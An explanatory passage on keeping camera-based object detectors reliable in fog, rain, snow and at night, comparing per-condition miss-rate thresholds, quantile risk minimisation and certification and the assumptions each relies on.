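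On DAWN, a separate threshold for each condition kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. With a single threshold for all four, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On the American pictures in BDD100K, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when the threshold was set on clear days. Night-time thresholds brought misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture, so many that a car that braked for each one would be undrivable. Very small miss budgets were impossible to meet, because the detector failed to find 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold.

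The guarantee assumes that the calibration pictures and the next picture are *exchangeable*, roughly meaning that the next foggy picture is like another random draw from the same pool. A new city or thicker fog breaks this assumption. The system also has to know the weather, and the camera-based methods that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to an average, so a detector could stay within a 20% limit by finding everything in light fog and nothing in the densest fifth of the pictures.

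*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers two other approaches. Quantile risk minimisation trains a model to keep its loss low in, say, 90% of domains, as a compromise between the average and the worst case. Certification proves mathematically that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a specified set.

| Approach | What it aims to ensure | Main assumption |
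| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate thresholds for each kind of weather | The expected share of missed objects stays within a budget | New pictures are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and the system knows the weather |
| Quantile risk minimisation | Loss stays below some level in most domains | New domains come from the same population as the training domains |
| Certification | The answer never changes within a specified set of inputs | The set includes the changes that occur in the real world |

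None of these assumptions is safe for a truly unseen shift. Setting a threshold for fog requires labelled pictures of fog, and a population of sunny, rainy and snowy domains may contain no fog. A certificate based on fog that obscures every object equally wouldn't cover real fog, which hides distant cars more than near ones.
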